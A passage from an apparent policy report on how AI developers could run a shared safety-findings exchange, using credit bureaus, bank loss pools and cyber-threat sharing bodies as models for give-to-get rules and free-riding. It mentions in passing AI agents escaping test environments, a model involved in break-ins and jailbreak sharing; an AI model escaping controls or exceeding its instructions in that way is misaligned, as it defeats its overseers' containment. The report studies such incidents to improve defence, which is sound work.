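| Exploitable flaw | Members can fix it, but outsiders with the same flaw stay exposed | Outsiders hear once members have had time to fix it | Attackers hear as soon as defenders do |
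| Test method | Test questions stay secret, but outsiders can't check the method | Works for questions that testers have retired | Anyone can check the method and adopt it |
| Lesson from an incident | The firm may admit more, but outsiders may repeat the mistake | The firm has time to warn those affected | Every firm can learn from it, but the firm that publishes is most exposed |

Delaying public disclosure of an exploitable flaw usually makes sense, because attackers could otherwise use the flaw while defenders are still preparing. But the delay is risky if the information leaks. In the SharePoint case, thirteen days passed between the first notice to members and the earliest known attacks. A leak in that period would have given attackers the flaw while most users knew nothing about it.

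*After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Microsoft responded by giving the restricted firms only a general written description, without the sample code that demonstrates an attack. A description is less useful to defenders, who have to do more work to build and test a fix, but it is also less useful to attackers if it leaks. An AI exchange could do the same with jailbreaks, giving members the full prompts and other developers a description of the technique.

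Delaying public release works less well when there may never be a complete fix, as with some jailbreaks. Members who wait for one may never tell outsiders about the flaw. A fixed release date avoids this, but it may arrive while members' models are still vulnerable. Telling no one makes the most sense when a flaw exists only in the finder's system and others could learn nothing from it, at least until the finder has repaired it.

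A test's method and its questions need different treatment. Other researchers can find errors in a published method, and firms that use the same one can compare results. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a good score may then show only that the model was trained on the answers. Similarly, the Forum published its scale for rating jailbreaks, but its members exchange actual jailbreaks in confidence.

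The case for open publication is strongest for lessons from incidents. An attacker learns little from the news that a contractor left a test network connected to the internet. If Anthropic had told only the Forum's members, a developer outside the club whose test network had the same fault might have kept running tests on it.

Open publication reaches more firms than a club does, but it is better only if firms publish enough. Suppose a developer has ten failures in a year that are worth sharing, and twelve other developers could learn from them. It would describe eight to a club with five other members but publish only two. The club would then deliver 40 warnings and open publication 24. If the developer were willing to publish four, open publication would deliver 48, more than the club.

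Nobody has measured how much more AI developers admit in private than in public. A steward could preserve some of the candor of a closed club and still inform outsiders by collecting accounts in confidence and publishing the lessons without names. With only six members in the club, though, readers might easily guess which firm had the accident.

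## How do give-to-get rules work in credit bureaus and other data pools?

A give-to-get rule lets a member receive only the kind or amount of data that it contributes. In the six-firm game, a firm that withheld its finding while the other five shared theirs got 25, compared with 21.5 if it shared. If a give-to-get rule denied that firm the others' findings, it would get only 10, from the accidents that the other five avoid, which is 11.5 less than if it shared.

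The rule works this well because every firm in the game has one finding a year and they all know this. Lenders come close to these conditions because they produce repayment records every month in much the same form. UK lenders have exchanged these records under written give-to-get rules for at least two decades.

### The UK Principles of Reciprocity

UK lenders pool their records through credit reference agencies such as Experian and Equifax, which act as data stewards. After discussions in the 1990s, the finance industry set up the Steering Committee on Reciprocity (SCOR), a forum of trade associations and agencies, to write rules for the pool. The central rule in SCOR's *Information Sharing Principles of Reciprocity* (2018) is that a lender receives data at the level at which it contributes, and should contribute all the data it has at that level.

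The main levels of data depend on how well a loan is being repaid. Default data cover accounts where the lender considers its relationship with the borrower to have broken down. Delinquent data cover accounts that are or have been at least three months in arrears. Positive data cover all other accounts, including those always paid on time. A full subscriber supplies all of these data, usually every month. A default-only subscriber supplies its defaults and generally sees only other lenders' defaults, though banks have special permission to see delinquent accounts too.

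The rule applies separately to each portfolio, or line of lending. A bank that shares full records on personal loans but only default records on credit cards sees full records when someone applies for a personal loan and only default records when someone applies for a card. It can't leave out accounts just because it would rather not share them, but it decides whether its records are accurate enough to share, which gives it some discretion.

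Any organisation that gives credit can subscribe. An insurer, for example, can take part if it lets customers pay their premiums on credit, but it can use the data only for decisions about that credit. A new subscriber signs a contract with an agency and can use the pool before contributing, but it must supply its own records within three months of first use. If it doesn't, the agency may suspend its access. An organisation that contributes nothing needs SCOR's written agreement to see any data.

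The Principles also limit what lenders may do with the data, so that sharing a customer's record doesn't help a rival win the customer. Lenders may use the pool to prevent over-borrowing, bad debt, fraud and money laundering, and to trace debtors and recover debts, but never to target a particular lender's customers. As an example of forbidden targeting, SCOR describes a lender that buys survey data naming people who hold a rival's credit card, then checks the pool to see which of them have no bad debts. The lender would then have a list of the rival's good customers.

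ABCUL's *Principles of Reciprocity* (2024), a guide for credit unions, sets out the permitted uses in a checklist. The main ones are:

| Data | Screening people who aren't customers | Choosing customers for a new offer | Assessing an application | Managing existing accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive data on individual accounts | No | No | Yes | Only to deal with arrears |
| Arrears and defaults on individual accounts | Only to identify high risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
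| Overall score that uses positive data | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Positive data on individual accounts are the most restricted because they would most help a rival looking for customers. A lender can see them when someone applies for a loan, but it can't search the pool for people worth approaching.

Monitoring relies heavily on the lenders themselves. Each lender names a compliance officer within 28 days of adopting the Principles, and its chief executive or another senior officer must confirm from time to time that it complies. The lender's contract with the agency should also include a right to audit how the lender handles the data.

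The complaints process is slow. A lender accused of a breach has 28 days to reply. If that doesn't settle the matter, SCOR considers it at a full meeting, gives the lender's chief executive 14 days to respond and then begins mediation. SCOR has no powers of its own, so if mediation fails, it asks the agency to enforce its contract with the lender. But a lender that stops sharing data loses access to everyone else's, which is probably a stronger deterrent than the complaints process.

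The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), later found in *Credit reporting* that SCOR was ineffective at driving change. By early 2026 the industry had a new governance body, as the FCA noted when it proposed wider duties to share data.

### How tiers let a cautious lender enter

If the pool demanded full records from everyone, some lenders would probably stay out, because sharing positive records helps rivals identify their good customers. Sharing a default record does a lender little harm, since rivals use it to avoid a bad customer.

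Suppose a cautious lender would gain 5 from seeing other lenders' default records and lose 1 by sharing its own. Seeing their positive records would be worth another 3, but sharing its own would cost it 8 in lost customers. Full membership would leave it 1 worse off, so it would stay out. A default-only tier would leave it 4 better off, so it would join, and the other members would see its default records.

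Some lenders that would otherwise have shared everything may also choose the lower tier. If sharing positive records cost a second lender only 4, it would gain 3 from full membership and join an all-or-nothing pool. If the pool also offered a default-only tier, the lender would choose that tier and gain 4, and the pool would lose that lender's positive records. Tiers are worth having if cautious lenders add more to the pool than other lenders hold back.

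A lender can also start in a low tier and move up, and SCOR allows time for this after a merger. When a bank that shares its extra card data merges with one that doesn't, the first bank can keep its existing access for up to 24 months if the merged group commits to full sharing, and for up to 12 months otherwise.

### Who joins a credit bureau, and when

Tiers reduce what a lender loses by joining, but the lender also needs something to gain. Pagano and Jappelli's *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (1993) models lenders that choose whether to share information. These lenders face adverse selection. A lender that can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones has to offer them all the same terms, which may be so poor that safe borrowers drop out.

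A simplified example shows why sharing helps. Two towns each have one bank, which has records on the town's residents but not on people who move in from the other town. Each year ten newcomers ask the bank for loans, and three of them will default. The bank earns 10 on each loan that is repaid and loses 40 on each default. Lending to all ten would lose 50, so the bank lends to none. With the other bank's records, it could lend only to the seven who will repay and earn 70.

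Pagano and Jappelli's main predictions follow the same reasoning:

- Lenders share more when borrowers move more. With twenty newcomers a year, the records would be worth 140 to each bank.
- They share more when borrowers differ more in how risky they are. If every newcomer were safe, the bank would lend to them all without seeing a record.
- They share more in larger credit markets and as information technology improves.
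- They share less when they fear competition. If the other bank could open a branch in town, the records would show it which residents to approach.
- Sharing increases lending when adverse selection is so severe that safe borrowers have dropped out. In the example, seven safe newcomers get loans only if the banks share.

The model also implies that a pool tends to grow once it starts, because each new member makes it more useful to the next.

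Pagano and Jappelli supported their predictions with historical and international evidence. *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2021) tracks individual lenders' decisions about whether to join PayNet, a US credit bureau for companies that finance business equipment such as trucks and computers. PayNet started in 2001 and has a strict give-to-get rule. To join, a lender must share all its past, present and future credit files. It can then buy reports on its applicants and existing clients, but it can't download the whole database and leave.

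PayNet also does much more checking than SCOR. It draws records directly from each lender's computer systems, audits them, and compares them with public filings and with what other lenders report. It excludes lenders that misreport. *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization* (2016) reports that joining took six months on average.

The 2021 study covers 218 lenders that joined by 2014, including eight of the ten largest in the market. It uses the credit files of 20,000 randomly chosen borrowers. Because members had to hand over old records, Liberti and colleagues could see what each lender's business looked like before it joined.

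Only 23 of the 218 lenders joined in 2001 and 2002, and they had to share their records without knowing what they would get back. Wells Fargo, a large bank, said at the time that "somebody has to take a leap of faith". The early members tended to be large, to lend in many regions and against many kinds of equipment, and to rely more on statistical models than on private knowledge of their borrowers. They had more to gain from better data and less private knowledge to lose.

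Liberti and colleagues used how often borrowers changed lenders to measure what each lender stood to gain and lose from sharing records. A lender has less to protect if borrowers in its home markets switch often, because it already faces competition there. Shared records would help it more in new markets where borrowers rarely switch, since outsiders probably struggle to tell good borrowers from bad there.

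The timing of joining fits this account. Lenders joined about a year and a half sooner if the switching rate in their home markets was one standard deviation above average (a typical difference between lenders), and about 1.6 years later if the rate was that much higher in the markets they might enter. Both effects are large relative to the average wait of 5.2 years.

After joining, lenders entered 20 per cent more new markets a year. The 2016 paper found that small lenders accounted for most of this expansion. In the year after they joined, they lent in 16 per cent more states and 17.5 per cent more industries. Large lenders barely expanded into new states or industries, but the share of small firms among their clients rose by more than a third. A pool can therefore benefit large and small members in different ways, which may help explain why the largest lenders were willing to share with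 the rest.

Joining also exposed members to more competition, as borrowers switched lenders more often in markets where more lenders had joined. But lenders outside the bureau lost business too. A non-member's borrower was nearly a quarter more likely to leave in any three-month period once another lender had shared that borrower's file. When membership doubled in a non-member's home markets, its market share fell by about an eighth, and the share of its borrowers who paid late rose by half a percentage point as it lost some of its better borrowers. Non-members joined sooner as membership in their markets increased, and Liberti and colleagues conclude that these losses eventually compelled them to share.

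That conclusion needs some caution because the data cover only lenders that joined and supplied their records. Some lenders may have stayed out and done well.

Brown and Zehnder (2008), in *The Emergence of Information Sharing in Credit Markets*, ran a laboratory experiment in which lenders could choose whether to share information about borrowers. Borrowers sometimes moved for reasons outside anyone's control, so lenders met borrowers they didn't know. Lenders shared significantly more often when they knew less about borrowers. Competition reduced sharing, but this effect seemed secondary. These findings are in the same direction as the PayNet results, though the participants presumably risked far less than a lender that might lose its best customers.

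In an earlier experiment, reported in *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment* (2007), Brown and Zehnder found that sharing credit information also made borrowers more likely to repay, because they expected a good record to help them get credit. The effect was substantial mainly when nobody could enforce repayment and borrowers dealt with a lender only once. A credit bureau thus gives its members both better information about borrowers and better behaviour from them.

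An AI developer would feel much less pressure to join a safety exchange than these lenders felt to join PayNet. Lenders outside PayNet lost good customers every year, whereas a developer that misses a warning may lose nothing until it has an accident, and may never learn that the warning existed.

### Pools for rarer losses

A lender's records describe what its customers did, whereas a developer's safety findings often describe its own failures. A closer comparison is ORX, an association through which banks pool data on operational losses, such as those from fraud, mistakes, failed systems and legal claims. Members report each loss of €20,000 or more.

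Banks also own Global Credit Data, which pools records of defaulted loans and of how much the lenders recovered. Many banks see few defaults on a particular kind of loan, such as shipping loans, so they need other banks' records to estimate what a default would cost. The give-to-get rule applies to each class of loan, so a bank that supplies its shipping defaults can see other banks' shipping defaults. Both pools check what members submit and remove the names of banks and customers before passing data on.

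Under a threshold such as ORX's, a bank must report every loss above €20,000, however few it has. A bank that reports its only two such losses has met the rule as fully as a bank that reports all 400 of its own. If members instead received data in proportion to the number of losses they supplied, the bank with two would receive less data, even though it has fewer losses of its own to learn from.

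Counting losses in money also makes the duty to report easier to check, because a loss should appear in a bank's accounts. But a money threshold leaves out near misses, which cost little or nothing. Google said its Gemini model did no damage in the break-ins that the company confirmed in September, so a rule like ORX's might not have required Google to report them.

### A firm with nothing to report

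Give-to-get rules suit loan records because the records are frequent, uniform and checkable. Serious safety findings are rare and varied, and often only the firm that made them knows they exist.

Rarity alone would make a strict rule unworkable. Suppose each firm makes findings at random, at a steady average rate:

| Average rate | Chance of no finding in one year | Chance of no finding in three years |
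|---|---|---|
| 100 a year | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| One a year | 37% | 5% |
| One every five years | 82% | 55% |

If each of six firms averaged one finding a year, a rule requiring one every year would shut out about two of them in a typical year. If they averaged one every five years, it would shut out about five. Judging contributions over three years would prevent most of these exclusions in the first case but not in the second.

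Excluding a firm that has nothing to report does harm without correcting any misconduct. If five firms in the six-firm game each had a finding and the sixth had none, the sixth would lose 15 if excluded, because it would miss all five findings. The other firms would lose a total of 12.5 from accidents that the sixth could have avoided. They would save little by excluding it, because they would already have prepared their findings for each other.

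A firm may have nothing to report because it is careful, small or lucky, or because it failed to look or is hiding what it found. A strict give-to-get rule treats all these firms alike, and gives a careless firm with many incidents better access than a careful firm with none. The rule would encourage firms to look for faults, since a firm that searched its test records would be more likely to find something to contribute. But it would also encourage them to submit trivial findings to keep their access.

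Safety findings are also harder to compare with one another than monthly repayment records, which are much alike. It is hard to say, for example, how many jailbreaks should count as equal to one account of a model escaping from a test. An exchange could avoid the comparison by sorting findings into categories, as Global Credit Data does with loans, and giving accounts of incidents only to firms that supply their own. But the narrower the categories, the more often an honest firm will have nothing to contribute to one.

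Suspending a member also has less effect in a safety data exchange than in a credit bureau. A lender needs a new report for each application, so losing access hurts it at once. A developer that has read a safety finding can keep using it after leaving the exchange.

Credit bureaus accept a nil return from members that have no data to share. SCOR's *Principles of Reciprocity Questions and Answers* (2006) covers the case of a lender that shares only defaults and has just launched a mortgage, so it may have nothing to report for months. The lender still complies if it has supplied acceptable test files, is able to send data every month, and reports defaults once they occur. Similarly, under the 2018 rules, a lender with no credit or store cards can see the extra card data that others share. If it later launches a card and doesn't share that data, it loses that access for all its products.

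These rules require a lender to share the data it has, however little that is. An AI exchange could similarly require a developer that tests its models' hacking abilities to report any escape by a model to the other members, and let the developer keep full access in years when none occurred.

This works only if someone can check the nil return. A PayNet member that hid a loan would risk discovery, because PayNet draws data from the lender's own systems and compares it with public filings. Usually nobody outside an AI developer can see its test records, except perhaps a contractor such as Irregular. In the six-firm game, a firm that hid its finding behind a false nil return would get the full 25, as if there were no give-to-get rule. An exchange could prevent this by refusing all nil returns, but it would then exclude honest firms that have nothing to report.

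Asking members for evidence that they searched would make false returns somewhat harder to file. Anthropic disclosed how many test runs it had searched for its own incidents. A developer that found none could likewise report how many runs it searched and how. The other members could then judge whether the search was serious, though they would still have to take the developer's word for what it found.

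## Do the largest members end up doing most of the giving?

In the six-firm game, all the firms were the same size, so none had more reason to give than the others. Real members differ in size, and economic theory supports two opposite predictions. The largest member may supply nearly everything while the small ones free-ride, or it may refuse to share because it has the most to lose.

### How small members exploit large ones

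Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small members of a group tend to exploit the large ones. A large member gets so much of the benefit from a public good that it may provide the good by itself, leaving the small members little reason to add more. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) applied this argument to military alliances and other international organisations. It concluded that members devote too little to the common effort and that the larger ones pay more than their proportional share. Data from NATO and the United Nations supported these conclusions.

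Suppose three firms share a pool of safety findings of size G. The largest firm values the pool at 10 ln G, the middle firm at 4 ln G and the smallest at 2 ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each addition is worth less than the one before. Each unit costs its giver 1. One more unit is worth about 10/G to the largest firm, so it gives until the pool reaches 10. At that point another unit is worth only 0.4 to the middle firm and 0.2 to the smallest, so neither gives anything.

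Together, the three firms value another unit at 16/G, so the best pool size for the group is 16. The table compares the two outcomes, assuming that in the second each firm gives in proportion to how much it values the pool.

| Firm | Gives when deciding alone | Net gain | Gives at the joint optimum | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 10 | 13.0 | 10 | 17.7 |
| Middle | 0 | 9.2 | 4 | 7.1 |
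| Smallest | 0 | 4.6 | 2 | 3.5 |

The largest firm gives 10 either way. The other two would have to give the missing 6, which would leave them worse off by 2.1 and 1.1. But the largest would gain 4.7, so it could pay them to contribute and still be better off.

Requiring only the smaller firms to give wouldn't enlarge the pool. If together they gave 6, the largest would cut its contribution to 4 and keep the pool at 10. To enlarge the pool, a contribution requirement has to bind the largest member too, even though it is the one already giving.

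A club with one dominant member may produce more than a club of equals, even if it is unfair. Three equal firms that each valued the pool at 5.33 ln G would place the same total value on it, but would build a pool of only 5.33.

These results assume that the pool is a single pure public good, that nobody can exclude a member that doesn't give, and that giving is voluntary. If the others could exclude the middle firm, for instance, it would rather give 4 to the shared pool, for a net gain of 7.1, than build its own pool of 4, for a net gain of 1.5.

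Military alliances don't fully meet the first assumption, because an army that deters an attack on an ally also guards its own country's coast and borders. Economists later extended the theory to cover these private benefits. The larger the private benefits are, the more closely each country's spending should follow its own needs, and the less small countries can free-ride.

Later tests on NATO broadly fit the extended theory. Larger members carried a disproportionate burden in the alliance's early decades, when it relied mainly on nuclear deterrence. The link between size and burden weakened after the mid-1960s, as NATO relied more on conventional forces. Zeckhauser, looking back on the original article, says its central point has held in many settings. He gives the example of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, in which Saudi Arabia had to cut production disproportionately to keep prices high.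 But he is judging his own theory, and a single cartel is not a systematic test.

A safety exchange also differs from the three-firm example in that a developer that shares a finding gains mainly by preventing accidents elsewhere, whereas the largest firm in the example benefits directly from what it adds to the pool.

That may still be enough to make a large firm share. In the six-firm game, a firm gains by sharing once each accident prevented at a rival is worth more than 1.2 to it. If one firm were three times as exposed as the others, it might gain 1.5 from each accident prevented, or 7.5 across its five rivals, which is more than the 6 it loses by sharing. It would share its findings without any rule, and the five smaller firms would still withhold theirs.

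### Why the largest may refuse to share

A large firm may already hold most of the data that a pool would contain. Suppose one lender has 80 records and two others have 10 each. Each record a lender receives is worth 1, and each record it reveals costs 0.5 in lost business. If all three share, the large lender gains 20 from the records it receives and loses 40 from those it reveals, for a net loss of 20. Each small lender has a net gain of 85.

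A give-to-get rule won't bring the large lender in, because it would lose 20 by joining even if it got everything the others have. The two small lenders could bring it in by paying it. They would gain only 5 each by sharing with just each other, and the large lender's records are worth another 80 to each of them, so they could easily pay it more than 20.

Evidence from many countries suggests that large banks hold back from sharing credit information. *Bank competition, concentration, and credit reporting* (Bruhn, Farazi and Kanz, 2013) found that countries where the three largest banks hold a greater combined share of assets are significantly less likely to have a private credit bureau. According to *The Impacts of Information Sharing on Competition in Lending Markets* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2014), a rise in that share from 60 to 93 per cent is associated with a fall of 17.6 percentage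 points in the likelihood of having a bureau. Where a bureau does exist, lenders in concentrated markets report less information to it.

Bruhn and colleagues argue that by sharing data, large banks would lose more of the profit they earn from knowing things that smaller banks don't. They did not find that concentrated markets had fewer public credit registries, which banks have to join. This supports their explanation, because if those markets lacked the institutions to run a database, they should have fewer public registries too.

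Still, these are correlations between countries and don't show individual banks refusing. A country with three dominant banks may also need a bureau less, since each bank already knows a large share of the borrowers. And in the United States, the early members of PayNet, the bureau for equipment lenders, tended to be large. Italy fits the theory better, since local lenders started its first credit bureau in 1990 and the national banks joined later.

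Large banks may also overestimate what they would lose. Turner and colleagues examined countries that moved to sharing full records, including loans repaid on time, and found no large or statistically significant change in bank concentration. They suggest this is partly because sharing agreements may forbid lenders from searching the pool for rivals' good customers, as the UK rules do.

This finding is only partly reassuring. An association of Australasian credit providers helped with the study. The countries that moved to full sharing may also have been those where the large banks expected to lose little. In addition, the measure would not capture customers moving among the three largest banks.

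A developer has less reason than a bank to fear losing customers this way. But if it tests far more than its rivals, it would still learn little from them and would tell them most of what they want to know.

### Dependence on one contributor in Automated Indicator Sharing

A single contributor has twice supplied most of the material in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a cyber-threat exchange run by the US government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set it up in 2016. Companies and public bodies use it to exchange machine-readable signs of attack and defensive measures. Taking part is free and voluntary.

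The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the yearly figures:

| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, but the volume of shared data fell by only 18 per cent. In 2022 one federal agency, which had shared about 9 million items, stopped taking part, and the volume fell by 92 per cent in a year. The Record quotes an earlier inspector general's report that attributed the agency's decision to "unspecified security concerns".

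The volume stayed low until a private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024. That year the platform supplied 89 per cent of the collection open to all participants and 83 per cent of the collection for federal agencies. The inspector general warned of overreliance on one partner, and the events of 2022 show why. In the three-firm example, if the largest firm left, the middle one would start giving and build a pool of 4. The AIS totals do not suggest that the remaining participants made up for the agency's departure in this way.

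These figures appear to fit Olson's prediction, but they don't confirm his explanation. The platform passes on data that its own customers contribute, so it probably spends very little on each item. It may give the most for that reason, regardless of how much it stands to gain. The number of items is also a poor measure of their value.

The largest contributor to an AI exchange might similarly be a testing contractor such as Irregular, which could pass on problems from several developers if its contracts allowed it. But the exchange would then depend on that contractor, much as AIS depends on the platform.

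CISA at least gave the inspector general enough data to measure the imbalance, whereas the Frontier Model Forum publishes no comparable figures.

### Fees, duties and testing labour

An exchange can charge its larger members more. FS-ISAC, a non-profit through which financial firms share information about cyberattacks, sorts firms into nine membership tiers by industry and by assets, revenue or assets under management. Its *A Global Community Protecting the Global Economy* (2023) explains that dues reflect a firm's exposure to cyber risk, so a firm pays roughly according to how much it has to protect.

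Firms in higher tiers also get more. In 2025, a firm in the lowest tier got one login for the main intelligence service, compared with 100 in the second-highest tier and an unlimited number in the highest. Automated data feeds were included with membership in the top four tiers, cost extra in the next three and weren't available in the bottom two.

FS-ISAC doesn't publish what each tier costs, but Health-ISAC, its counterpart for the health sector, does. Health-ISAC charges from $2,400 a year for organisations with revenue below $100 million to $95,000 for those with $100 billion or more, and gives them all the same benefits. Large members pay much less for each dollar of revenue, since an organisation with a thousand times the revenue of another might pay only about 40 times as much.

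Fees pay for running an exchange, but they don't by themselves produce findings. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, submitting information is voluntary in every tier, so a large bank can pay its dues and share nothing. FS-ISAC does reward sharing by considering a person's sharing activity, along with their expertise, when it chooses members of the committees that set the regional threat level. Public information doesn't count as a submission unless a member can connect it to something that happened at its own firm.

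An exchange could also use fees to pay the members that contribute most. This would help when a large firm refuses to share because it learns little from the others, as with the lender that held 80 records. But paying for each finding would reward members for splitting one finding into several.

A firm's duties can instead grow with its activity. An exchange could require each firm to search all its tests of a given kind and report every incident, rather than supply a fixed number of findings. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 runs would have about a 10 per cent chance of finding any. The rate would differ between developers, since the incidents came from a particular fault, but a fixed quota would still be much harder for a smaller firm to meet.

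A duty of this kind gives large firms more work without requiring them to share a larger fraction of what they know. Each firm's duty depends only on its own activity, so the largest firm can't cut its giving as the others give more, as it did in the three-firm example.

Small members with few findings could contribute testing labour. A developer could lend engineers for a few weeks a year to check whether other members' jailbreaks still work, or to test a repaired system. Engineers from several members could also rate the same jailbreaks independently, to test how consistent ratings are under the Forum's framework.

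Labour is easy to count, but its quality is hard to judge, and a member could send people with little experience. A large developer may also be reluctant to let a rival's engineers near an unreleased model. The engineers could start with jailbreaks that the finder has already shared and with models already on sale. Even this could be a strain for a small developer with only a few people who can do the work.

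### Who is large among AI developers?

Banks can use assets to decide who is large. AI developers have no equally obvious measure, and different measures predict different findings.

| Measure | Findings a large firm is likely to have | Difficulty in basing duties on it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Jailbreaks and misuse by the public | Misses models that aren't yet on sale |
| Computing power | New dangerous abilities | Cloud companies use much of theirs to serve customers |
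| Internal use of AI agents | Agents that exceed their instructions or escape controls | Outsiders can't check it, and it may show how far a firm has automated its research |
| Safety staff | Test results and defences | The firm's duties grow each time it hires |

Requiring members with more safety staff to share more findings would in effect penalise them for hiring those staff. Safety headcount is more useful for deciding how much testing labour a member can spare than how many findings it owes.

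The number of users is a useful measure because firms often announce it, but it would have been a poor guide to the incidents of summer 2026, which happened during tests and didn't involve the public. A developer with few customers could run thousands of agents internally and see more of these failures than a rival with a popular chatbot. An exchange could avoid choosing one measure by setting a separate duty for each kind of finding. Public use could determine the duty to report jailbreaks, and internal agent use could determine the duty to report escapes.

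None of these measures shows how much a firm values the pool, which determines who gives in Olson's theory. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are much larger companies than Anthropic and OpenAI, but they have other large businesses to rely on if the public or the government turns against AI. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on AI almost entirely, so in this sense they may be the largest members of the Forum. That would be consistent with the Forum naming only these two as sources of particular material, though it may have chosen them because those examples were already public.

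## How can a member seem to contribute while giving little?

A member can often meet a minimum contribution requirement with material that helps nobody. This hidden free-riding can be harder to notice than silence. Rivals will probably ask why a developer has sent them nothing all year, but if it sends forty reports, they may never suspect that it held back the important one.

### Stripped, trivial and late reports

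A member can seem to contribute by sending a stripped report, which leaves out what the recipients need. For example, a developer might report that it fixed a fault that let an AI agent escape from a test, without saying that the test network was connected to the internet. Its rivals would learn that escapes happen but not what to check in their own tests.

Lawyers also remove details from reports for good reasons, such as protecting the organisation that the agent broke into. A rival doesn't need that organisation's name to check its own networks, but it does need the cause. This is harder when the cause itself is confidential, perhaps because it would identify a contractor. An honest developer can then say that it has left out the cause and explain why, so that the others at least know what to ask about.

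A member can also satisfy a contribution rule by sending many trivial reports. A developer might submit 200 jailbreaks that are all rewordings of one prompt, when a single filter would block them all. A new member that doesn't yet know what the others find useful might do the same in good faith. But that member also sends its serious findings, which a free-rider withholds, and it can cut back on trivial reports when the others ask.

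A serious report can be worth little if it arrives too late. Suppose a developer discovers in March that a jailbreak works on several companies' models. It protects its own model at once but tells the others only in June, after attackers have used the jailbreak against them.

Some delays are reasonable, because an investigation takes time. The UK government's *Cyber threat intelligence information sharing guide* warns that information might be inaccurate if shared too soon and lose its value if shared too late. The developer's actions in the meantime help to show whether its delay was reasonable. If it knew enough in March to change its own model, it knew enough to send a short warning and follow up with the details.

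### Why counting reports makes this worse

In the six-firm game, sharing a finding lowered the giver's payoff by 6 and raised each recipient's by 3. Suppose a developer has one such finding and a large stock of reworded jailbreaks. Sharing a jailbreak lowers the developer's payoff by 0.1 and raises each recipient's by 0.1. If the club requires ten reports a year, the developer will send ten jailbreaks, lose 1 in total, and keep the serious finding to itself. If the club raises the quota to 90, the developer will send 90 jailbreaks and lose 9. The other members will have more to read but still won't have the serious finding.

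Scoring each report by its value to recipients doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the club gives 1 point for a jailbreak and 30 for the serious finding, and requires 90 points. The developer can send 90 jailbreaks at a cost of 9, or the finding and 60 jailbreaks at a cost of 12, so it will choose the jailbreaks. It would share the finding only if the finding scored more than 60 points, twice what its value to recipients justifies.

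A scoring rule therefore has to reflect how much a member gives up by sharing a report. Members usually give up the most when they report their own failures, so those reports need especially high scores. The club should also give few or no points for repetition, since recipients learn almost nothing from the ninetieth rewording of a jailbreak.

### The Cyber Threat Alliance's points system

The Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) scores its members' contributions. It is a non-profit through which competing cybersecurity companies, such as Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, exchange technical signs of attack. In Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017), one of the alliance's founders justified a contribution rule by pointing to the resentment that can arise when large companies contribute most of the information.

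The rules work in four steps:

1. A member connects its systems to the CTA's platform and submits observables, such as the internet address of an attacking computer or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. It can add context, such as who the attacker may be or which industry was the target. Each submission carries the member's name.
2. An algorithm scores the submission. In 2017 it gave five points for an observable that the platform hadn't seen before and ten for each piece of context, according to Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017).
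3. The member must reach a minimum score, which in 2017 was 10,000 points a day. The CTA's chief executive, Michael Daniel, later described a weekly requirement in SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar*.
4. A member that reaches the minimum gets everything that the others have shared. Each member keeps its own copy of the database, which in 2017 updated every five minutes by default.

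Under the 2017 scores, a member could meet the daily minimum with 2,000 new observables and no context, or with 400 that each had two pieces of context. The rule also favoured speed, because a member earned the five points for an observable only if nobody had submitted it before. Jenkins (2022), who was the CTA's chief analytic officer, says in *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice* that the algorithm rewards both context and timely sharing, but he doesn't give the scores in use by then.

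When it became a formal non-profit, the Cyber Threat Alliance (2017) announced that members would eventually get more access if they contributed more information or more valuable information. But five years later, Jenkins described a single points threshold for access. Under that rule, a member with 10,000 points sees as much as one with 50,000, so members have no reason to contribute more than the minimum. Graded access would give them a reason, but it would leave smaller members with less information to protect their customers.

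Members can also game the points for context to some extent. In 2017, easy context, such as the common name of a malicious program, apparently earned the same ten points as a well-researched judgement about who was behind an attack. A member short of points would probably add the easy kind. Daniel expected the algorithm to improve as the CTA learned which kinds of context its members found most useful. By 2022, however, Jenkins still found that members' automated systems often didn't use the context they received.

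The threshold doesn't prevent members from holding back their best information. Jenkins says no member shares everything, and the CTA doesn't expect them to. Some share only signs of attack they have seen at several customers, to avoid exposing a victim. Others have contracts that forbid sharing samples from a customer's network. An automated feed may also draw on one team's data and miss another's. A free-rider could use any of these innocent reasons as an excuse.

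Jenkins writes that there are "no free rides" in the CTA. Its members had shared nearly 300 million observables by 2022, or about 150,000 a day, but this total doesn't show how useful they were. The 2017 article from Palo Alto Networks is more informative. It reports that many members found 40 to 50 per cent of the shared data new to them and could use most of that directly, but the company was promoting the CTA as a founder, and the article describes its early days. Daniel told SC Media that the CTA had never had to expel a member for freeloading, which might mean that the rule works or that the minimum is easy to meet.

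Under a separate arrangement, CTA members share research with each other under embargo before publishing it, so that everyone can prepare defences before attackers read it. In Palo Alto Networks' *Frenemies With Benefits* (2025), the company's Michael Sikorski, who sits on the CTA's board, calls this one of the CTA's most valuable recent benefits. His team expects other attackers to adopt a newly published technique within about 48 to 72 hours. The member sharing the research gives up little, because it was going to publish anyway and still gets the press coverage. AI developers could do the same before they publish a paper on a new jailbreak, but the arrangement doesn't cover findings that a member never intends to publish.

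### How hard it is to judge a contribution's value

Researchers have tried to measure the quality of threat-intelligence feeds, which are lists of indicators (signs of a possible attack) that companies buy, share or download free. Their results suggest that a club would struggle to judge how much a member really gives.

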